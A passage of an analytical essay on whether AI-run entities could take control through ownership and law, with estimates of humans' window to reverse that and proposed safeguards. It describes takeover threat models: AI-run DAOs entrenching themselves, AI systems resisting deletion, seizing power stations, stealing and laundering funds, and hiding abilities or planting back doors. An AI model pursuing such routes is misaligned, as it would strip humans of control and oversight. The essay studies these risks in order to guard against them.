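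In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* that the Treasury had exceeded its authority. Willett (2024), writing for the court, reasoned that the sanctions law applies to property, that property must be something a person can own, and that nobody can own a program that nobody can alter, remove or keep others from using. The sanctions had not stopped the hackers from withdrawing their money, because the contracts kept running as before.

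Officials still have other ways to act against such a program. Dutch and American authorities had already arrested or indicted three of the developers. Officials can also make a mixer less useful by scaring honest users away, because the fewer people use a pool, the easier it is to trace a withdrawal, and anyone can trace one from a pool with a single user. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* adds that the court's reasoning would probably not cover the many DAOs that keep some control over their services.

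Critch's DAOs would probably be among those. They keep improving their methods and making new kinds of deals, which is difficult with contracts that nobody can change. An immutable contract would be a good place for a DAO to store tokens, but it couldn't stop a court from seizing a block of flats.

### Assets in many countries

Property spread across many countries is slow to recover because each country has its own courts. Between 2009 and 2015, officials and their associates stole about $4.5 billion from the Malaysian state fund 1MDB and spent much of it abroad on property, art and a yacht. By 2024, the United States had returned about $1.4 billion to Malaysia. The former shareholders of Yukos have collected a far smaller share of what Russia owes them.

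Financial assets can be easier to reach, because a few firms hold a great many of them. Within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, most of it at one Belgian company, Euroclear. They could also freeze an AI-run fund's shares and bonds if they agreed the fund was a threat.

### The reversal window

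Whether a reversal succeeds depends largely on timing. Entrenchment is the point after which humans can no longer take back control at a cost they could bear. The reversal window is the time they have to spare before that point:

reversal window = time of entrenchment − time of noticing − time needed to act

If the result is negative, humans are too late.

*What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* gives no date for entrenchment, but the start of year two, or day 365, is a fair guess. By then, the DAOs house and feed many people and have armed drones. Executives and intelligence agencies could notice the problem by day 150, when the DAOs do business with almost every major company. The public notices during year two, perhaps on day 450. Two real cases give a wide range for the time needed to act. The Ethereum fork took 33 days, and the Russian state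 took about 520 days to recover Yukos's main oil fields.

Now suppose entrenchment requires large, well-defended facilities that take two years to build. If construction begins on day 180, as in the story, entrenchment moves from day 365 to day 910.

| Humans notice on | Time needed to act | Window with Critch's timings | Window with two-year construction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 150 | 33 days | 182 days | 727 days |
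| Day 150 | 520 days | −305 days | 240 days |
| Day 450 | 33 days | −118 days | 427 days |
| Day 450 | 520 days | −605 days | −60 days |

Slow construction gives humans 545 more days in every row. In two of the three rows where they would otherwise have been too late, they have months to spare. If entrenchment depends on physical construction, this is strong evidence against the idea that AI-run entities could take over through ownership before production changes.

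The gain from slow construction is smaller if it also means that people notice the transfer later. They can easily miss a change of shareholders in a way they could not miss ten thousand free houses a day. If they start to respond only when they see the finished facilities on day 910, they will be too late by however long the response takes.

Humans may also have to build something before they can run what they take back. If a government takes back a power company but needs new control systems and a new data centre to run it, building them will take the government as long as it would take anyone else.

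### What could close the window before anything is built

Entrenchment may not require buildings. If humans could no longer feasibly reverse a transfer by day 150, officials who noticed it that day would be too late, even if they acted as fast as Ethereum's users did. Critch's stories describe several obstacles that could make reversal infeasible that early, and there is real-world evidence for some of them.

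Dependence on AI-run services is the most serious obstacle to undoing a transfer, because it makes a reversal more damaging for everybody. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations, although a fix was available within hours. A government that shut down an AI supplier with as many customers would knowingly cause similar damage, and there might be no fix.

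However, a government can often keep the service and replace whoever controls it. In September 2008, the insurer AIG was about to fail, and banks around the world relied on its promises to cover their losses. The US government lent it $85 billion, took almost 80% of the company and replaced its chief executive, while AIG kept operating. This worked because other people could run AIG. If an AI system had run it, and no person understood its contracts, the government would have owned the company and still depended on the system.

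The DAOs' popularity could make officials hesitate to undo a transfer. In Critch's story, some religious leaders call the DAOs and their products a miracle. Even without free houses, the DAOs could give away software, advice and entertainment from the first week. The closest real case is TikTok, a free video app with about 170 million American users, which then belonged to the Chinese company ByteDance. In April 2024, Congress required ByteDance to sell the American business by 19 January 2025 or stop operating it. The Supreme Court upheld the law, but the app was offline for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement until a deal closed in January 2026. Trade talks with China also contributed to the year's delay, so popularity explains only part of it, and it did not prevent the sale.

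Governments may also defend a company they profit from. In 2016, the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect about €13 billion in back taxes from Apple, which employed thousands of people there. Ireland fought the order in court until it lost in 2024. This is good evidence that a government will resist a reversal for economic reasons, but Ireland did collect the money after the final ruling. In one of Critch's slow stories, countries with looser rules attract automated companies and grow richer, and stricter countries have to relax their rules or fall behind.

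Pensions would give ordinary people a stake in AI-run companies. Suppose a pension fund keeps 60% of its money in shares, and a third of those shares are in AI-run companies. If the government declared the shares void, the fund would lose 20% of its assets. A third is plausible, since the seven companies at the centre of the AI boom made up about that much of the S&P 500 in 2025, although humans still run them. Losses on this scale might not stop a government from voiding the shares. It could instead order the companies to replace their AI systems with human managers and let the shareholders keep their shares. The pension fund would then lose only the value the AI systems had added.

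Finally, there may be no legal grounds to sue. Critch points out that American antitrust law focuses mainly on harm to consumers, which is hard to show if a company's products are cheap and plentiful. The Tornado Cash ruling is direct evidence that such gaps in the law matter. More than two years after the sanctions began, Willett called the government's worries about money laundering legitimate but ruled against it because Congress had written the sanctions law in the 1970s without such software in mind.

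A determined government can usually find a legal reason to undo a transfer. Russia used tax claims against Yukos, and American officials used data privacy against Grindr's owner. Gaps in the law therefore mainly slow governments that are careful to follow it. Property owners have good reasons to want such a government, even if it would be slower to stop a flash economy.

### Whether the major states would step in

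In the discussion of Critch's post, the researcher Carl Shulman argued that a few governments could stop the process and would want to. Shulman put the GDP of the United States, its NATO allies and Japan at more than $40 trillion and China's at more than $14 trillion, in a world economy of more than $130 trillion. Their combined share is around two-thirds on a consistent measure. Shulman's figures imply about two-fifths because only the world total is adjusted for local prices. AI and computing are even more concentrated in these countries. These states have regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction.

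The argument also depends on honest AI advisers. If AI systems are aligned well enough not to lie blatantly about a coming extermination, they will tell the leaders of the major powers that they and everyone else are about to die. Within a country, the AI systems would help the government suppress any AI company or product that tried to overthrow it. Internationally, only a handful of governments would have to agree, and they could give up a good deal of growth and still be ahead of everyone else. Shulman compared their motives to those that have prevented nuclear war, which are much stronger than the altruism needed for ideal climate policy.

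Critch asked whether this meant that America and China would not race each other to give up control over their AI systems. Critch saw at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would do so this century and cause human extinction, and at most about a 3% chance that a single system would take over the world. Shulman accepted that the two countries might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, but thought they probably wouldn't.

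Another participant suggested that advisers could be honest but wrong. For example, military AI systems might make hair-trigger threats and sincerely tell their governments that this was the safest strategy. Shulman replied that AI systems powerful enough to be in charge of nuclear weapons should not be awful at forecasting the danger.

Shulman also named one exception, saying the balance could change if AI allowed tiny firms or countries to match the great powers in AI capabilities or weapons of mass destruction before the great powers could block them. Slow production makes this less likely where a small country would need its own chip factories or missiles. It protects less against the theft of AI software, which a thief can copy in hours.

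Shulman's argument is convincing for a threat that leaders recognise as deadly, but weaker for the early months of a flash economy. Honest advisers might raise the alarm on day 60, when only dozens of DAOs exist, which would give humans 90 more days than if they noticed on day 150. But at that point, the DAOs have only made legal, profitable contracts. A leader told that brokerage software may cause a catastrophe in two years has a motive much more like the one for cutting carbon emissions. Slow construction helps here too, because the danger would have time to become obvious before it was too late.

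### Safeguards and their costs

The DAO's investors recovered their money because its rules made everyone wait to withdraw funds. A law could impose a similar delay on large transfers of control, for example by having a neutral party hold the shares for 30 days while a court can still cancel the deal. At 5% interest, a 30-day delay on a $5 billion purchase costs about $20 million, or 0.4% of the price. Sellers who need money urgently would suffer most. The law would have to count a buyer's small purchases together, as a board's spending limit must, so that the buyer couldn't avoid the delay by splitting up a large one.

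Exchanges could cancel suspicious trades more often, but the possibility of cancellation makes trading riskier. Suppose a trader buys a share for $10 during a crash and sells it for $30 a few minutes later. If the exchange cancels only the purchase, the trader has sold a share they don't own and may have to buy one for $40. After the 2010 crash, traders told regulators that uncertainty about cancellations affected their willingness to trade, according to the official report reproduced in Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010). That September, the SEC approved clearer rules on which trades the exchanges would cancel.

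Ownership registers would help people notice a transfer earlier. Since 2016, British companies have had to name anyone who holds more than 25% of their shares or votes. A register for AI-run entities would also have to record which AI system makes the decisions, since the same system may run companies with different owners. But registers reveal private information, and the European Union's highest court struck down general public access to them in 2022 for that reason. Someone also has to check the entries. For years, Britain's register accepted names without verifying anyone's identity.

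Identifying AI agents would let officials act faster. If banks and suppliers dealt only with AI agents listed in a public register, as in the A-corp proposal, officials could stop an agent's business by deleting its entry. A hacker or an authoritarian government with access to the register could shut down any company the same way. Deleting an entry would also not affect trade between AI-run entities that never check the register.

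DAOs could avoid immutable code so that a court would always have someone to give orders to. But whoever can change a contract may also be able to empty it, which is one reason users wanted Tornado Cash to be immutable. After the theft from The DAO, Buterin advised programmers not to put more than about $10 million into most contracts until they had better tools. Such a limit reduces the damage from any one mistake but rules out many large, legitimate uses.

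Dependence requires a different safeguard, because a government that notices a transfer early and has every legal power to undo it may still be unable to do without an AI supplier. Since January 2025, the European Union has required banks to plan how they would leave the computing suppliers that their critical services rely on. For AI-run services, a serious plan would include a second supplier, employees who can still do the essential work, and regular practice in switching over. A company that pays for these measures has higher costs than a competitor that doesn't, so few would adopt them unless the law required everyone to.

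## Whether finance and law would be the main route

Waiting periods, ownership registers and backup suppliers would protect people against AI-run entities that gain power by buying assets. These safeguards would help much less if AI systems could take power without owning anything, or if people lost power through political and cultural changes that no court could reverse.

Two questions help show how much depends on finance and law. The first is whether humans would still lose power if AI-run entities could hold no claims. The second is whether the loss would last if those entities held claims but never built anything. There are several competing accounts of how humans would lose power, and the answers depend on which account one accepts.

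### Losing everything lawfully

One participant in an online debate about AI and property argued that AI systems could take nearly everything humans own without breaking any law. They could do this if they were much smarter than today's companies, responded to the same market incentives and had no goodwill towards people. Their methods would be manipulative advertising, small print, influence over regulators and lobbying for new laws. Companies already use all of these methods legally. The participant concluded that market competition would not make AI systems treat people well, so someone would have to make them do so.

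Courts can block some of these methods. In 1965, a federal appeals court in Washington considered the contracts of a furniture shop that sold goods on instalments. If a customer missed a payment on her latest purchase, the shop could take back everything she had bought over several years. The court held that judges may refuse to enforce terms that are too one-sided. But such a rule protects only customers who go to court, and a legislature can repeal it. Lobbying is the most dangerous method on the list because it can change the laws that limit the others.

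The participant's historical example was enclosure. English villagers had long grazed animals and gathered fuel on common land. Between about 1760 and 1830, Parliament passed thousands of acts that divided this land among private owners, and many villagers became landless labourers.

An opponent in the debate replied that enclosure proved the opposite, because it probably made farms more productive, England went on to lead the Industrial Revolution, and living standards eventually rose for every class. The opponent accepted that many people were worse off at first, including during "Engels' pause", the decades in the early nineteenth century when output grew much faster than wages. The first participant answered that most of the people who lost their land stayed poor until they died, whatever happened to later generations. A change can also be terrible for humans even if it creates more winners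 than losers, for example if the winners are a trillion AI systems and a handful of people.

I agree with the first participant, because the later recovery depended on wages. The villagers had lost their land, but factories needed their labour. In a fully automated economy, people who lost their property could not sell their labour either. But full automation requires robots as well as software, so slow robot production would leave many people with some bargaining power for years.

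Enclosure is weaker evidence that AI systems themselves would benefit. Landowners dominated Parliament and most villagers had no vote, so one group of humans used the law against another. A third participant remarked that human elites using AI against everyone else is a different danger from AI systems acting against humanity. The first participant agreed that "most" humans would lose, not all.

### Why AI systems might defend property

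AI systems that are good at using property law might also want to keep it. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi proposes letting AI systems with lasting goals earn wages and own things, so that they would have something to lose in a revolt. Assadi works at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs.

Assadi asks why the other 49 American states don't expropriate Alaska, where non-federal property is worth about $1 trillion. They have enough votes to change the Constitution and would easily win a war. Assadi's main answer is that everyone else would wonder who was next, and people who expect to lose their property stop working and investing. The same fear could restrain AI systems. If a group of them took everything humans own, each member would have to worry that the others would take its share next.

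Between 1918 and 1921, the Bolsheviks in Russia nationalised industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and took steps towards abolishing money. In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi says that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. Russia was also fighting a civil war after years of world war, so expropriation explains only part of the collapse.

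This argument would hold even if humans produced nothing and lived entirely on rents and dividends. The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, objected that AI systems could then take property only from those who produce nothing. Assadi replied that AI systems that are useful today will later become obsolete. A system that expects better models to replace it, but hopes to keep its savings, should oppose a rule that lets others take property from the unproductive.

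Filan then supposed that the best AI systems do 60% of all work and weaker ones do 40%, and that the best never become obsolete. Assadi thought the weaker systems might still strike or demand higher wages after seeing what happened to humans. Filan pointed out that the best systems could destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers. Assadi answered that the weaker systems could wreck the computers first, since a data centre is easier to ruin than a field. They did not settle how hard it would be to protect the computers.

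A more basic objection is that AI systems might agree to expropriate only humans. Assadi accepts that they could do this if they coordinated almost perfectly, but doubts they would. They may hide their abilities from one another, and they can't easily commit to honouring an agreement after one of them becomes stronger. Even an AI system that several parties jointly design to enforce a treaty could contain a back door. Assadi adds that treating all AI systems as slaves would give them a reason to unite against humans.

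The expulsion of the Cherokee is a difficult case for this view. The Cherokee had treaties with the United States, many had taken up settled farming, and in 1832 the Supreme Court ruled that Georgia's laws had no force on their land. The government expelled them a few years later anyway. Assadi blames racism and too few police to keep settlers out, and argues that the expulsion harmed the United States by making other tribes less willing to negotiate. But white landowners did not conclude that they would be next. If two groups are distinct enough, one can rob the other without frightening its own members, and humans and AI systems would be very clearly distinct.

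AI systems might also gain property through taxes that formally apply to everyone. Suppose a government taxes land at 5% of its value each year. A retired couple with a house on $200,000 of land would owe $10,000 a year. An AI-run company that could earn 15% of the land's value each year would owe only a third of that income, and could buy the couple out. The owners of less productive AI systems would lose too, so they might join humans in opposing the tax. AI systems would also need political influence to get the tax passed, and the right to own property would not give them a vote.

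Assadi expects property rights to protect humans only if AI systems enter the economy gradually. A single system that could defeat everyone else within days would have no partners to scare off by stealing, so Assadi sees no practical reason for it not to take everything. He puts the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5% to 10%. He expected a gradual transition partly because the best models still struggled with everyday tasks such as booking a flight, but that evidence is already out of date.

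### The payoffs of trade and conflict

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) use game theory to reach a similar proposal, but theirs depends on humans having something to sell. They start from present law, under which an AI system is property that its owner may delete. If a system's goals overlap 40% with its owner's and another system's overlap 80%, the owner has good reason to replace the first system, and that system has equally good reason to resist.

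Salib and Goldstein treat humans and AI systems as two players. Each can either ignore the other or attack, which means trying to disempower the other permanently. The AI systems' payoff comes first in each cell of the payoff matrix.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems ignore | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

The AI systems do better by attacking whether humans attack (1,000 rather than 0) or not (5,000 rather than 3,000). The same is true for humans, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if neither had attacked. Salib and Goldstein chose the numbers for illustration, and the result depends only on how the payoffs rank.

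A law against deleting AI systems might not be enough. Salib and Goldstein suppose that such a law raises the payoff of an AI system that obeys demanding humans from 0 to 1,500 and lowers the humans' payoff from 5,000 to 3,500. The AI system then does better by obeying than by revolting. But the solution is fragile, because AI systems need more than 1,000 to obey and humans need more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving them alone. If a successful attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division could satisfy both. Humans would also be tempted to repeal a protection that costs them money.

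Contracts work differently because both sides gain. An AI system might invent a vaccine in return for computing time, for example. In the model, each trade is worth 3 to each side if courts enforce the contract. An attack ends all future trade, so after 1,667 trades each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have gained by attacking. The game becomes:

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
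| AI systems attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AI systems trade | 0 / 5,000 | More than 5,000 each |

Peace is now possible but not certain, because each player does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, and to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think granting AI systems contract rights would help here too, by showing them that humans intend to trade.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and write that including it would generally just require more trades. That holds only for small discounts. If the first trade is worth 3 and each later trade counts for 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series of trades is worth 3/0.001, or 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Trading is better only if the discount per trade is below 0.06%. For a player who discounts the future by 10% a year, trading is better only if it brings more than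 about 500 a year, a tenth of the gain from a successful attack.

Those gains also have to continue after AI systems can do every job better than people. Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage, which depends on what a worker gives up by doing a job. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour would give up $500 of income by doing them. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes an hour. Likewise, an AI system whose goal is to find prime numbers might pay people to maintain its servers so it can use all its chips for mathematics.

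This works if the AI system lacks chips, but if it lacks energy, people compete with it because they use energy to live. Salib and Goldstein accept that such a system would do better to take the power supply and let humans "starve in the dark". Slow construction could worsen this problem by keeping electricity scarce for years, but it would also ease it, because AI systems would need people to build and run the power stations in the meantime.

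Another objection is that AI systems with property rights would eventually own nearly everything. Humans might still be rich, as South Koreans became rich by trading with a much larger American economy. But wealth could make AI systems strong enough to stop trading with humans. Salib and Goldstein would therefore attach duties to the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to buy weapons or political influence, or to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and they would have to disclose how they use their computing power.

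Another of their examples can be extended to show how ownership and strength interact. Suppose a war between humans and AI systems would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives them more than that. If the AI systems' chance of winning rises to 95%, they can expect 76% and humans only 4%. Peace is then better for both sides only if humans hold between 4% and 24%. If humans still own 60%, the AI systems gain by attacking. In this model, property law prevents war only if the human share falls as AI systems grow stronger.

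Humans own every A-corp, so the A-corp proposal doesn't give AI systems wealth of their own, which also means they have less to lose.

### Economy, culture and state together

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that the danger requires no revolt or plan to take power. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. These systems also cannot function without people, so they have to keep people alive and reasonably willing to take part.

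AI could weaken both kinds of influence at once. American workers have received about 60% of the country's output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy. If machines do the work, most people lose the wages they spend and the leverage they get from being able to strike. A state that taxes AI profits instead of wages has less reason to listen to its citizens. AI systems may also produce much of what people read and watch, and provide some of their companionship.

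These changes reinforce one another, which makes them hard to stop. Voters could ask the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from automation can spend some of the profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion. If they succeed, they become richer and can spend more. A reform that protects only shareholders or only workers would leave the other channels open.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay comfortable or even become richer, but have less and less say in what the economy does. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. If the economy grows 20-fold while the human share of income falls from 100% to 10%, people have twice their old income. But if AI-run companies' demand for land makes housing four times as expensive, that income buys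 only half as much housing, even though it may buy more software and medicine.

The argument may underestimate how long institutions can last without the conditions that produced them. Norway was already a democracy with strong courts and political parties when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one while drawing much of its public revenue from oil. Pensioners also keep their votes after they stop working. These cases are only partly reassuring, because Norway still needs workers, soldiers and officials, and pensioners have working relatives. No state has yet been able to do without nearly all of its citizens.

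Shulman's argument that the major powers would step in assumes that governments still act for their people and have honest AI advisers. But governments that had come to depend mainly on AI companies for revenue and administration might see the danger and still have too little reason to act.

In this account, finance and law are one of several routes by which control could pass to AI-run entities. Shareholders could own every company and still lose influence over what those companies lobby for. Slow change in physical production delays the loss of physical jobs more than the loss of office jobs, because software can spread through existing computers. News, entertainment and political advice can also change without new factories.

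### Taking things without buying them

An AI system that could seize a power station would have little reason to buy it. This is the situation in the classic story of AI takeover, in which one system becomes vastly more capable than people in a world much like today's and defeats everyone before they can respond. Because it starts with almost no money, factories or other resources, it needs extraordinary abilities, probably including persuasion and hacking.

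The AI systems in the flash economy use force only after they have built their own infrastructure. Their purchases make the later seizure easier, so they need a smaller advantage in ability than a system that starts with nothing.

Other scenarios involve less force. In one of Christiano's, people hand over more and more decisions until AI systems' goals shape the future, without anyone seizing anything. In another, misaligned systems wait for a moment of weakness, such as a war or serious cyberattack.

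The argument for direct seizure is that property rights protect an owner only while someone enforces them. The usual reply is that an attacker also has to keep things working afterwards. A system that killed the engineers at a power station would soon lose its own electricity unless it had robots to replace them. This is a serious obstacle when robots are slow to build, but less of one if the system can control people instead of killing them, or can take over existing machines.

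Seizure can also start with the theft of financial assets. The hackers who stole ether from Bybit could then use it to pay people who knew nothing of the theft. An AI system could steal money in the same way and spend it lawfully. Fast payments would help it, but neither a waiting period for takeovers nor a ban on AI ownership would prevent the theft.

### Two tests for the flash economy

The accounts answer the two opening questions differently.

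| Account | Would humans lose power if AI-run entities could hold no claims? | Would the loss last if they held claims but built nothing? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful dispossession | Most people might, but to the human owners of AI-run companies | For as long as states enforced the claims |
| Property rights as protection | More probably, because AI systems would have nothing to lose in a revolt | Humans would keep some property, and AI systems would still need human workers |
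| Gradual disempowerment | Yes, as machines replaced people in work, culture and government | Possibly, but people would keep the bargaining power of physical work |
| Direct seizure | Yes, if the attackers were strong enough | Only if existing machines could run without willing humans |

Applying the first question to Critch's story means removing the GasCoin, shares and contracts that the DAOs hold in their own names. Human-owned companies could still run the same software and let it negotiate for them. Almost every major company could be relying on it by day 150, because an agent needs permission to sign a contract but doesn't need to own anything. The commissions would go to human shareholders.

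The purchase of the real estate companies would change more, because a human-owned fund would have to make it and the fund's owners could then sell the shares or replace the software. Later events depend less on ownership. An AI system could advise heads of state on disarmament without owning a company, and whoever controlled armed drones could threaten those leaders without having bought the drones.

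A ban on AI ownership would therefore remove one source of AI systems' independence, but would not stop them from gaining influence through delegation or force. It could also have the drawback described by Assadi and by Salib and Goldstein, since a system that cannot lawfully own anything has nothing to lose by breaking the law.

Suppose the DAOs own half of the world's large companies at the end of the first year and never build a factory, a robot or a drone. Such a position can last a long time, as it did for landlords in Ireland. In 1870, only about 3% of Irish farmers owned their land. The rest paid rent to landlords, many of whom lived elsewhere and built little on the land. The landlords' position depended on law and on the British state's willingness to enforce it.

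Landlord ownership in Ireland also ended through law. After decades of rent strikes and political campaigns, Parliament lent tenants the money to buy out their landlords, most generously from 1903. By 1929, about 97% of Irish farmers owned their farms. The landlords had been powerful for generations, but their tenants still worked the land, and many could vote by the time of the reforms.

The DAOs' position would be reversible in the same way, at least while people kept their votes and ran the mines, power stations and police forces. To make it permanent, the DAOs would need something besides the shares, such as services no government could replace or armed machines no government could defeat. The shares could help pay for both, though the machines would take years to build.
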